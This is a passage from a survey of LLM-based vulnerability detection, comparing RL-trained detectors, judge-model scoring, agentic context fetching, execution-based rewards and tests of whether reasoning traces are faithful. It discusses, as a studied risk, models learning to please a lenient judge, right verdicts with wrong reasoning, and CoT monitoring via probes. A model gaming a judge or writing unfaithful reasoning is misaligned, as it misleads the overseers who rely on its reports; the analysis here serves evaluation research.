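A small model needs some SFT before reinforcement learning, because otherwise it finds too few flaws to earn any reward, but too much SFT can hurt the final model. In *From SFT to RL*, the model that started from five epochs of SFT finished 9.1% below the one that started from three. The first version of *VULPO* used a single epoch and also found that longer SFT hurt the final model. With DPO, longer SFT helped.

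Li and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. A heavily fine-tuned model tends to write similar answers each time, and GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. For example, suppose that two models both succeed on 20% of their answers. If the first has a 20% chance on every function, the share of its groups of eight that are mixed is

$$1 - 0.8^8 - 0.2^8 \approx 83\%$$

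If the second model always solves one function in five and never solves the others, none of its groups are mixed, so it learns nothing even though its average score is the same. DPO also requires mixed groups, but it collects its pairs only once, so continued exploration matters less.

By the same logic, Li and colleagues dropped every vulnerable–patched pair on which the SFT model had failed or succeeded in all eight attempts. Training became more efficient, but Pairwise Pass@1 fell by a relative 14.7%.

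Some of the dropped pairs probably became solvable as the model improved. The filter also removed some pairs that could have been useful for training from the start. For example, a model might find the missing NULL check in three of eight answers about the old Intel driver, but still report it in all eight answers about the patched one. It would fail the pair all eight times, so the filter would drop the pair, even though the answers about the old driver include both successes and failures.

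Ordering the data from easy to hard didn't help much either. Most of the pairs were very difficult for the model, so it could solve little in the later stages of training.

Putting each vulnerable function in the same batch as its patched version gave a small gain, about one point of Pairwise Pass@1 in one comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns the subtle differences between the two versions when it trains on both at once. The gain may be small because GRPO still calculates the advantages separately for each function, so pairing changes only when the model trains on each one.

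### Four failures in five

The table compares Pairwise Pass@1 on the main test set of about 985 pairs, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Model | Pairwise Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.45% |
| GRPO with a reward based mainly on the verdict | 11.52% |
| SFT | 14.95% |
| DPO | 16.94% |
| OpenVul | 21.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, untrained for this task | 22.50% |
| VULPO | 22.60% |

The second row is the reconstruction of Simoni and colleagues' method from the previous section. The fairest comparison is between OpenVul and the SFT model, because OpenVul started from the same kind of SFT. Reinforcement learning added about six points, compared with two for DPO.

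VULPO has four billion parameters and matches DeepSeek-V3.1, which is more than a hundred times larger. However, VULPO trained on thousands of functions from the same dataset as the test pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had only a prompt. With 985 pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly one point, so the 0.1-point difference between these two models is not meaningful, and the 1.5-point difference between VULPO and OpenVul could be chance. The VULPO and OpenVul studies also share authors, data and a base model.

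It is also unclear which reward was used to train OpenVul. *From SFT to RL* states that each experiment builds on the best settings from the earlier ones, which suggests the checklist reward. But the recommended default in the released code is the plain root-cause reward. OpenVul's score therefore can't show which reward is better.

Even the best models in the table still fail on nearly four in five answer pairs. Most of these failures are probably missed flaws. An earlier version of OpenVul, which scored 19.28%, reported the target flaw in neither the vulnerable nor the fixed code in 71% of its answer pairs. It reported the flaw in both in 4.7% of pairs, about twice as often as the SFT model, so training made it somewhat more likely to report a flaw that a developer had already fixed.

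Several attempts help. OpenVul's Pairwise Pass@8 is 47%, compared with 35% for SFT, and the model card *VULPO-4B* recommends generating eight answers per function.

Conventional analysis tools did far worse on these functions. Flawfinder, which searches for risky calls such as `strcpy`, flagged 204 of 984 vulnerable functions but identified the root cause in only 16. CodeQL found one. The test was unfair to CodeQL, which normally needs a project that compiles but had only fragments of code here.

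The strongest general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2025. Besides DeepSeek-V3.1, they include Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 19.7%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 16.0%. The studies give no scores for 2026 frontier models, so they don't show whether a small specialised model would still be competitive.

### A flaw in a keyboard driver

*VULPO* includes an example of the trained model's output for CVE-2023-1079, a use-after-free in the Linux driver for ASUS keyboards. A function in the driver sets the brightness of the keyboard's lights while holding a lock, releases the lock, and calls `schedule_work` to queue a task to run later. If someone unplugs the keyboard before the task runs, the kernel may free memory that the task needs.

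VULPO's model found this flaw and described it correctly. Several larger models labeled the code safe or named the wrong type of flaw, mainly because they treated the lock as proof of safety. The patched version calls a new function that checks whether the keyboard is being removed before queuing the task. VULPO's model identified this check and labeled the code safe.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about how long objects stay in memory and doesn't merely match patterns. Its analysis is certainly better than a guess, but a model could have reached both answers by learning a simpler rule, that a call to `schedule_work` with no visible check means use-after-free and a visible check means safe code.

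The trace for the vulnerable version is somewhat suspect. After a description of what the function does, the statement that "the main concern is the use-after-free" comes before any analysis of how the memory could be freed. The trace also includes the conclusion that nothing cancels the queued task, although the input didn't include the code that runs when the keyboard is removed, which is where a driver would normally cancel such a task. The judge checks only whether the stated cause matches the CVE, so it would give this argument full reward.

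A better test would be a driver that calls `schedule_work` the same way but safely cancels the task elsewhere, with the cancellation code included in the input. A model that follows the simple rule would raise a false alarm.

### Does the model learn to please its judge?

A model trained on a judge's decisions could learn to write what the judge tends to accept, whether or not it is true. If the same judge also scores the test, the results will look better than they should.

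The choice of judge can change scores greatly even without any training. In the first version of *VULPO*, GPT-4.1 mini credited DeepSeek-V3.1 with finding the target flaw in 70% of its answers about vulnerable code. In *From SFT to RL*, on a nearly identical dataset, GPT-OSS-120B credited the same model with only 26%. The grading instructions also differed, but GPT-OSS-120B's low error rate suggests that GPT-4.1 mini accepted many wrong analyses.

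The first VULPO model trained on this lenient judge's decisions. Its published scores imply a Pairwise Pass@1 of at least 36% by that judge, compared with 22.6% in the revised study. The difference could come from the new judge, the new checklists or both, so it doesn't prove that the first model had learned to exploit GPT-4.1 mini. But a lenient judge rewards vague or half-right explanations, so training on its decisions would make them more common.

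That judge also scored a small test on 31 pairs of functions with vulnerabilities from 2025 onwards. VULPO got 75 of its 248 answer pairs right, while DeepSeek-V3.1 got 35. All six comparison models got more pairs backwards than right, reporting the old flaw more often after the fix than before it. This could be chance, given so few functions, or the judge may confuse similar flaws, so the test is weak evidence that VULPO generalises to new code.

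OpenVul is the detector whose answers Li and colleagues rescored with a second judge, which tests this objection directly:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Pass@1 | 21.08% | 20.89% |
| Pairwise Pass@8 | 47.01% | 48.63% |
| F1 | 38.25% | 38.45% |

The small differences and the kappa of 0.85 are good evidence that OpenVul didn't learn tricks that work only on GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that supplied its rewards.

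These results are weaker evidence that the accepted analyses are right, because both judges could make the same mistakes. Kappa measures only how much the judges agree, so an answer that both wrongly accept counts as agreement. If both accepted the same five wrong analyses out of every 100 about vulnerable code, a fifth of the roughly 25 in 100 that OpenVul gets credit for would be wrong, and neither the scores nor kappa would reveal it.

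The two judges are likely to share some mistakes. Both rely on the same reference material, so an error or omission in a CVE description could mislead both. If they use the same grading rules, both will ignore extra false alarms and give full credit for the right cause even when one of the steps leading to it is wrong. Both are language models that were probably trained on much of the same public text, so they may accept the same kinds of fluent explanation.

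The human checks don't rule this out. The 400 answers that Li and colleagues verified by hand came from Qwen3-4B before training, so it had not yet had a chance to adapt to a judge. For *VULPO*, two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's decisions and found them highly consistent with human judgement, but the later check of 400 found an error rate of about 15%. A more convincing test would have security experts read a few hundred of the trained detector's accepted answers alongside the full code, without knowing either judge's decisions.

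## Tying the analysis to evidence in the code

A judge that checks only the stated root cause gives full reward for a correct cause even when the argument for it is wrong. Lu and colleagues tried to make the argument sounder with DAGVUL, a detector that writes its analysis as a graph in which every inference must cite the steps it depends on. Other researchers let the model look up code it hasn't been shown, or run the program to check whether a reported flaw is real.

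### A bounds check as a graph

This invented function copies `n` bytes of text into a 16-byte buffer, then adds the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C:

```c
void save(const char *src, size_t n) {
        char buf[16];
        if (n > 16)
                return;
        memcpy(buf, src, n);
        buf[n] = '\0';
}
```

A text of exactly 16 bytes passes the check and fills the buffer, so the zero byte lands just past the end. In DAGVUL's format, an analysis would look roughly like this:

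| Step | Kind | Content | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact | `buf` has 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15 | |
| 2 | Fact | The function returns early if `n` is above 16 | |
| 3 | Fact | `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into `buf` | |
| 4 | Fact | The last line writes a zero to byte `n` | |
| 5 | Inference | After the check, `n` is at most 16 | 2 |
| 6 | Inference | The copy writes at most 16 bytes, which fit | 1, 3, 5 |
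| 7 | Inference | If `n` is 16, the zero goes to byte 16, which is outside `buf` | 1, 4, 5 |
| 8 | Conclusion | Overflow in the copy: ruled out | 6 |
| 9 | Conclusion | Out-of-bounds write in the last line: confirmed | 7 |

Facts must come directly from the code, without interpretation. Each inference cites earlier steps by number and names the kind of analysis it uses, such as following data through the program or working out which values a variable can take. The verdict is "vulnerable" if any flaw is confirmed, and "safe" only if every conclusion rules a flaw out. If a developer changed the check to `n >= 16`, step 5 would limit `n` to 15 and step 9 would rule out the out-of-bounds write.

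The name comes from "directed acyclic graph", a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. No step can support itself, even indirectly. DAGVUL also restricts the order of the steps. If the model has already written steps $v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}$, the next one must come from the set

$$\{\,v \in V : \text{pa}(v) \subseteq \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\},\; v \notin \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\}\,\}$$

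where $V$ contains all the steps of the graph and $\text{pa}(v)$ contains the steps that $v$ cites. After the four facts, only step 5 is allowed, because steps 6 and 7 both cite it. VULPO's trace about the keyboard driver, which named a use-after-free before analysing how the memory could be freed, would break this rule.

The rule applies only to the graph's form. If the model misreads the check as `n >= 16`, it will infer that `n` is at most 15 and conclude that the code is safe, and its citations will still satisfy the rule.

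### A teacher that knows the flaw, and a two-part reward

To get training data, Lu and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 the reference root cause for each function and had it write a step-by-step analysis. This is rationalisation, which did badly when Li and colleagues compared it with rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent copying by rejecting any analysis that used the reference's own terminology or was too close to it in meaning (a similarity score above 0.8 from an embedding model). They gave DeepSeek-R1 three more attempts and dropped the sample if those failed too.

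DeepSeek-R1 then converted the surviving analyses into graphs. An ordinary program deleted steps that didn't lead to any conclusion and discarded graphs in which an inference behind a confirmed flaw cited nothing. Two researchers read 200 graphs and found none invalid. The final dataset has 4,041 graphs of vulnerable code and 4,116 of patched code.

The filter should stop the student from learning to cite facts missing from its input, but the teacher still had information about where to look. Deleting the dead ends may also make the graphs less realistic, because a detector working on new code will reach many of them.

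The student model learned the format through SFT on all the graphs. It then went through GRPO on 2,178 of the shorter samples, writing 16 answers to each, with the reward

$$R = \omega_1\,\delta_{\text{close}} + \omega_2\,\delta_{\text{final}}$$

The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ set the balance between the two parts. A program computes $\delta_{\text{close}}$ by checking that every path from a fact ends in a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 determines $\delta_{\text{final}}$ by judging whether the conclusion agrees with the reference.

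Neither part of the reward depends on whether the facts match the code or whether the inferences follow from those facts, so a complete graph with the right conclusion can earn full reward despite a false step in the middle. Some of the missing checks look easy to automate. For example, a program could confirm that `buf` has 16 bytes.

Training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's analyses with complete graphs from 33% to 73%, leaving more than a quarter incomplete.

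### Fewer false alarms, but more missed flaws

Lu and colleagues tested DAGVUL on SVEN, a public dataset of real vulnerabilities. They removed 303 of its 417 samples because the same commits appeared in the training data, which left 114, half of them vulnerable. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Two rows are each missing one patched function because the model's answer had no readable conclusion.

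| Method | Flaws explained correctly | False alarms on patched code | Precision | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 44 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 57.14% | 65.67% |
| Step-by-step, SFT | 49 of 57 | 46 of 57 | 51.58% | 64.47% |
| Step-by-step, GRPO | 36 of 57 | 31 of 57 | 53.73% | 58.06% |
| Graph prompt, no training | 32 of 57 | 17 of 56 | 65.31% | 60.38% |
| Graph, SFT | 32 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 72.73% | 63.37% |
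| Graph, SFT and GRPO (DAGVUL) | 33 of 57 | 3 of 56 | 91.67% | 70.97% |

F1 understates DAGVUL's advantage. The gap between recall and false positive rate is about 53 points for DAGVUL, compared with 19 for the untrained model and 5 for SFT on step-by-step analyses. But DAGVUL's recall is lower, at 57.89%. It explained 11 fewer flaws than the untrained model and 16 fewer than the SFT model. This tradeoff is good for a developer who has to read every alarm, but poor for an audit in which a missed flaw would do serious harm.

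The test is small. With 57 vulnerable functions, the standard error of the recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{57}} \approx 0.065$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 13 points in either direction. A similar calculation for F1 gives about 10 points, so the 5-point lead over the untrained model could be chance. The fall from 33 false alarms to 3 is far too large for that.

These scores also can't be compared with those of OpenVul or VULPO. The untrained Qwen3-8B explained 77% of the SVEN flaws in this test, while the untrained Qwen3-4B found about 9% of the flaws in the test that Li and colleagues used. Model size is unlikely to account for such a large difference, so SVEN's flaws are probably much easier to explain or the scoring is more lenient.

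### Which part of the method helps

After training with the same judge-based reward, a model that wrote ordinary step-by-step analyses had 31 false alarms and an F1 of 58.06%, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain DAGVUL's result.

When Lu and colleagues removed the reward for complete graphs, the Qwen model still explained 33 flaws, but its false alarms rose from 3 to 12 and its F1 fell to 64.71%. Perhaps requiring a complete graph makes a model less likely to flag code on weak evidence. On a second base model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, the same change raised false alarms only from 9 to 12, so the effect may be smaller than the Qwen result suggests.

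Removing the judge's reward instead lowered F1 to 59.70%. This result is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues excluded answers without a readable conclusion from the scores. The published percentages are possible only if they scored 73 of the 114 answers.

The same problem affects one of DAGVUL's best results. When the prompt named the CWE to look for, the Qwen model's F1 was 77.50%, but only 76 answers were scored. Counting the unscored vulnerable functions as misses would lower the F1 to about 66%, below the 68% that SFT and ORPO reached. When the model was trained without the reward for complete graphs, all its answers were readable and its F1 was 75.47%, so that reward may have hurt performance in this setting.

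The Llama version has no such gap in its data. With the CWE given, it scored 78.90%, compared with 76.11% for the best setup of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models explained 43 of the 57 flaws, but Llama raised 9 false alarms and Claude raised 13. That difference is too small to establish which is better, though matching a much larger 2025 model is a good result for an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Fetching callers, callees and types

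A graph can include only facts that the model has been given. Some functions are impossible to judge without context, so Lu and colleagues used program-analysis tools to collect related code in advance. The tools trace callers up to three levels back, find the functions that the target function calls, and look up the global variables it uses. They also trace each type name to its original definition, so that the model can determine, for instance, how many bytes a field holds.

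An agent collects context while it works. The model requests a function or a search, a tool returns the result, and the model decides what to look up next. For the Intel driver, an agent could fetch `devm_kasprintf` to learn that it may return NULL, then fetch the general flash driver and find that it accepts a missing name.

Nie and colleagues built an agent around VulnLLM-R. The agent starts from a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Direct calls are easy to find because the function's name appears in the code. A call through a pointer doesn't include that name, so the agent lists every function whose parameters match the call's arguments in number and type.

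The agent then examines each function that outside input can reach. The model first receives the code along three randomly chosen call paths leading to the function. It can request other functions by name, but only for a few rounds, because a large project may have thousands of functions to check. Nie and colleagues trained the model for this task on traces from OpenAI's o3 that ended in the right verdict.

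The VulnLLM-R agent found more vulnerabilities than CodeQL or AFL++ in five projects from a US government security competition, including the web server Nginx and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. CodeQL found two, and AFL++ ran for 24 hours on each entry point. Agents built on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had somewhat higher recall than VulnLLM-R but raised more false alarms.

The test counted a vulnerability as found if the model flagged any function that the official patch changed, whatever reason it gave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions examined in FreeRDP, or 55%. Flagging that many at random would count as finding 80% of the vulnerabilities whose patches change two functions.

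The same agent then found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular projects. This is better evidence of ability, because the agent can't have learned about an unrecorded flaw from its training data. The agent's practical value also depends on how many false alarms developers had to read to find those 15.

### More detections, often for the wrong reason

*DREA* divides the work between two models. A strong "planner" forms a hypothesis about the flaw and identifies what evidence would test it. A cheaper "explorer" searches the repository with read-only tools and returns the relevant code and a summary of its findings. The planner then revises its hypothesis and requests more evidence, and the cycle typically runs for about ten rounds.

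One of the paper's examples shows why this can help. A Python function publishes a draft document after checking that the user has permission to publish. The check only tests whether the user may publish in general, and the default policy allows anyone to. Similar functions elsewhere in the project check permission for the particular draft. The flaw, CVE-2021-43781, is not apparent from the function alone, but reading the policy and the similar functions reveals it.

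The test set contains 100 pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one patched, each with its full repository. The table shows results for three planners, first with the model given only the function and then with the two-model system. Counts are out of 100. The Lucky Hit Rate is the share of correct "vulnerable" verdicts that came with wrong reasoning.

| Planner | Vulnerable functions flagged | Flagged with correct reasoning | Lucky Hit Rate | Patched functions flagged | Pairs with both verdicts right |
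|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 → 80 | 23 → 36 | 41% → 55% | 32 → 45 | 19 → 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 → 59 | 29 → 32 | 46% → 46% | 43 → 38 | 26 → 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 53 | 31 → 36 | 26% → 32% | 25 → 28 | 21 → 30 |

Without the repository, the models did about as well on pairs as guessing, which would get 25 right. All three did better with the repository, but only DeepSeek's gain is clearly larger than chance.

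The reasoning improved much less than the verdicts. DeepSeek flagged 41 more vulnerable functions but gave the wrong reason for 28 of them. The other 13 analyses were sound, but DeepSeek also raised 13 more false alarms on patched code. *DREA* attributes the higher Lucky Hit Rate to the extra detections being harder cases. Another possibility is that a model given more code finds more to flag, whether or not it is relevant.

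When the reasoning was wrong, the models often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw. This is a convenient shortcut because some input is nearly always unchecked. The planners also did worst on flaws that consist of a missing protection. DeepSeek got both verdicts right in 69% of pairs involving cross-site scripting, where untrusted text reaches a web page, but the three planners did so in only 0% to 20% of pairs involving improper access control.

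More searching didn't guarantee a better analysis. DeepSeek's runs averaged 1.2 million tokens when it detected a vulnerability and 1.7 million when it missed one. A single model with the same search tools but no separate explorer got only 24 pairs right and flagged 64 patched functions. *DREA* suggests that raw code overloaded the single model, though the system with an explorer also had the benefit of a second model.

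In the exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex also fetched their own context and reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.48% and 81.40%. These scores aren't consistent with a run on all 114 functions in the SVEN test, so they aren't directly comparable with DAGVUL's 70.97%. Lu and colleagues also point out that a fair evaluation of agents would have to consider how they choose tools and context.

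### Running the program instead of asking a judge

For some flaws, an evaluation can run the program instead of using the judge. CyberGym, a benchmark of more than a thousand real vulnerabilities, takes this approach. An agent receives a program's source code and a description of a bug, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026).

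The test programs include sanitizers, which detect memory misuse at run time and report where it happened. In the example above, a call with `n` equal to 16 would trigger a report about the last line, but not after the fix. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) accepts sanitizer reports and crashes as confirmation, but not time-outs or memory leaks. It counts crashes of the same type at the same place in the code as one.

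A reproducible crash proves that the program has a fault and that some input can reach it, but not that this is the fault the model described. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), complex C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways, so a detector could flag the wrong line and still produce a crash. Also running the patched version helps connect the crash to the known flaw.

An agent's written explanation of a vulnerability may be wrong even when the agent has found an input that crashes the program. It can find that input by trial and error without understanding why it works. The crash may also occur far from the root cause, as when one function frees memory too early and another uses it later.

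The absence of a crash is weak evidence that code is safe, because many flaws never cause one. The Python function with the wrong permission check would run normally while publishing someone else's draft. Race conditions depend on timing, and some code needs special hardware. Someone would have to make a memory allocation fail at the right moment to test the Intel driver, and even then the driver might not crash.

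Testing repairs can cover some of these cases. In *CWE-bench* (2026), an agent has to find and fix vulnerabilities in a repository without being told what they are. It succeeds only if the fix blocks the known attacks and the project's existing tests still pass. Such a test could in principle include the attempt to publish another user's draft. It would also catch a model that attributed the vulnerability to the wrong line, if the model's fix followed its explanation.

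### Crashes as a training reward

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (January 2026) found that reliable signals from running code were often unavailable for vulnerability detection, so training relied on labels instead. Some later work does use execution. *MiMo-V2.6*, published in October, describes using reinforcement learning to train agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. An answer earns the reward only if it causes a crash whose type and location match those in a reference report. The developers chose fixed rules over a judge model because judges gave different verdicts on the same input across runs.

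*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a planning model that writes instructions for a separate, unchanged model. Plans earn the largest reward if they lead to a crash in the vulnerable version only, and partial credit for earlier progress. On 200 new CyberGym tasks with GPT-5.5 carrying out the plans, the trained planner succeeded on 84.5% and the untrained one on 72.5%. The number of tasks that ended in an unrelated crash fell from 20 to 5, even though such crashes earned partial credit. Training therefore seems to have made the agents better at triggering the intended vulnerability, as well as more persistent.

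Both projects train models to reproduce a flaw that someone has already described. Neither reward depends on a written account of the root cause, so the results don't show that execution rewards would improve a detector's explanations.

Execution can also test a narrower claim than "this code is vulnerable". In *SWE-Test* (2026), a model must find an input that makes a program take a particular branch. The model scores 2 points for reaching the branch, 1 for reaching only the function that contains it, and a fraction of a point for getting part of the way. This tests the model's reasoning about which code can run, a common source of error in the traces TrapEval examined. A similar check could confirm a step in one of DAGVUL's graphs, such as the inference that `n` can still be 16 at the last line.

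Other agents still learn from labels. *Antares* (2026) trains a model with GRPO to search a repository and locate the vulnerability. A program computes the reward from the agent's search and answer, without a judge. The agent can only read files, so it never tests whether the flaw is real. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning "reshapes rather than eliminates the labeling problem". Even when training uses execution, someone has to collect known flaws, their fixes and versions of the program that still compile.

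### What frontier agents find in real software

The strongest agents of 2026 are far more capable than the small detectors. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Agents in that benchmark normally receive a description of the bug, so the score mostly measures how well they reproduce known flaws.

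Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a more direct test of discovery, on real software. Its results from May cover Claude Mythos Preview, which scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human experts, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. They agreed with the high or critical rating in 62.4% of cases.

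This precision is impressive because vulnerabilities are rare in ordinary code, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. But the figure covers only findings the model rated as serious, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to the model, uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Some of what Claude finds would never show up as a crash, such as the silently disabled protections that Ticong (2026) describes in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*.

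Checking the findings has become the bottleneck. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. A more critical account by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic's records marked 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

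Maintainers may not have had time to deal with the findings, so the small number of fixes isn't good evidence that the findings are wrong. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public records leave out flaws that partner companies find and fix in their own products.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. VulnCheck complains that the service leaves maintainers to validate its findings. The sample is small and comes from one project, and some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs. But the rejections suggest that the 90.6% figure for findings rated as serious may not hold for everything an agent reports.

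## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

A maintainer can confirm that a reported flaw is real without knowing whether the model found it through the reasoning it wrote down. The repair is the same either way, but the difference matters for predicting how the model will handle other code. For example, a model that reacts to a familiar name may still flag the function after the flaw is fixed.

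### True, false and faithful

A reasoning trace can be faithful even when it is wrong about the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that removes an entry from a cache. An outdated comment describes a call to `cache_remove` as removing the entry, but the call only deletes a key from an index. The function frees the memory a few lines later and then uses it in a logging call. The model correctly reported a use-after-free but relied on the comment, so it blamed a line that runs before anything has been freed. A judge model made the same mistake. The first model's explanation may still describe quite accurately how it reached its verdict.

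The opposite case is harder to spot, because nothing in a correct trace looks suspicious. Hu and colleagues report one suggestive example, in which Anthropic's Sonnet-5 called both the vulnerable and the patched version of a Linux function vulnerable and cited a CVE number. The number can't have come from the code, so the model may have recognised the function and remembered that it once had a flaw. That memory would produce the same verdict for both versions, regardless of the trace's reasoning about pointers.

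Hu and colleagues also report that flawed reasoning is as common with correct verdicts as with incorrect ones. This is weak evidence that the verdicts don't depend on the reasoning. If they did, sound reasoning should lead to correct verdicts more often, but with only two possible verdicts, a model that faithfully follows a flawed argument will still often be right by luck.

### Testing one short trace

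Here is a shortened version of the sound analysis of the Intel driver:

> `devm_kasprintf` returns NULL if memory runs out. The driver stores the result without checking it. Later code may dereference the NULL name. Verdict: vulnerable.

The most direct test is to alter a step. A researcher could change step 2 to "The driver returns an error if the result is NULL", delete everything after it, and have the model continue, with the code itself unchanged. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses alterations like this, which break the argument but keep the language coherent. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.)

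If a false step in the written reasoning changes the verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe", the verdict depends on that reasoning. If the verdict stays "vulnerable", either the reasoning made no difference or the model checked the false step against the code and rejected it, as a good analyst would. The model may correct the false step in the text that follows, which would show that it rejected the step.

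Because the researcher wrote the false step, a changed verdict shows only that the model can follow a trace it is given. When the model writes its own trace, the name `devm_kasprintf` might still determine what all three steps contain. Deleting step 2 is a weaker test than altering it, because the model can still infer the missing step from the code without writing it.

Researchers can also cut the trace after step 1 and require a verdict. Step 1 is equally true of the patched driver, so it supports neither verdict. If the model already answers "vulnerable" with high confidence, steps 2 and 3 didn't determine its answer. But the model might have detected the missing check while processing the code, in which case the later steps accurately describe an analysis it had already done. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of a trace to the difficulty of the task, and an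 easy flaw may not require written steps.

The patched driver helps separate these explanations. If the shortened trace leads to "vulnerable" for both versions, the verdict probably comes from something they share or from a general tendency to flag code. If it leads to "vulnerable" only for the unpatched version, the model is using something that differs between them, though that could be a superficial sign of the patch.

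To plant a hint, the researcher could add a comment such as "flagged in security audit" to the patched driver. If this reliably changes the verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", the comment caused the change, because nothing else is different. If the trace then mentions only pointers, it omits something that affected the verdict. This is the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness these tests can give, but it applies only to the planted hint. A model unaffected by the comment could still rely on function names.

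The last test examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether, for example, the driver lacks the NULL check. If the probe succeeds on activations from before the trace begins, those activations already contain the information, but the model may not be using it to reach the verdict. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the verdict changes.

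### Probes on 200 vulnerability analyses

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind OpenVul, tried this on vulnerability analysis in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Their main model was DeepSeek-14B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of 200 pieces of code, its output had to state whether there was a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The tasks covered injection, memory safety and use-after-free. They could score 176 of the outputs, of which 114 were correct.

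They then fed each prompt back into the model with up to 256 tokens of its own text and averaged the activations over those tokens. They used the probes to predict whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed exploitability.

Fixed rules assigned the labels based on wording. For example, they labeled a text "identified a vulnerability" if it contained a suitable phrase without a matching negation. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that these labels record what the text states, not whether it is correct, so the invented overflow in the Intel driver would get the same label as the real missing check.

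The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random text containing the step above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. But a classifier that used only the words in the text did about as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than the text the model was processing.

In 170 of the 200 cases, the model was reading only the text that came after its reasoning block, because the researchers' data preparation had removed everything else. Most of the probe results therefore concern the explanation that followed the reasoning and reveal little about the reasoning itself.

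The intervention is more informative. A probe defines a direction $d$ in the space of activations, along which texts that identify a vulnerability differ from texts that don't. Li, Ma and colleagues replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + (m - h \cdot d)\,d$$

where $d$ has length 1 and $m$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ over other cases. This erases whatever the direction encodes about the case at hand and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

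The intervention changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. Only 36 of the 59 cases had a readable verdict both with and without the intervention, so the true number of changes could be higher. The original text identified a vulnerability in 27 cases, and the intervention removed that statement in 13 of them. The p-values were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the statements, uncorrected for multiple tests, so the evidence is only suggestive.

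Even if the effect is real, it would still fit an unfaithful model. The researchers changed the activations while the model read the code as well as while it wrote, so the verdict could have changed without any written step contributing. If the name `devm_kasprintf` triggered an internal signal of a likely flaw, and that signal produced both the verdict and the sentence about a flaw, erasing the signal would change both. Li, Ma and colleagues call their result causal evidence "relevant to faithfulness" and don't claim to have shown that the traces are faithful.

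### A jury with the answer in hand

The same study tested whether judge models could recognise a correct analysis. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and voted on each part of the analysis. The study also included traces from two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. This table adds up the published results for all three:

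| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury agreed with the human label on 87 of 171 analyses, or 51%. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 60%.

In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's argument that a null character inside a text could cause an overflow because `strlen` would stop there and underestimate the space needed. The program uses `strlen` to count the text's $n$ characters, reserves $2n+1$ bytes and copies the text in twice. The copying functions stop at the same null character as `strlen`, so the two copies and the final zero byte fit exactly.

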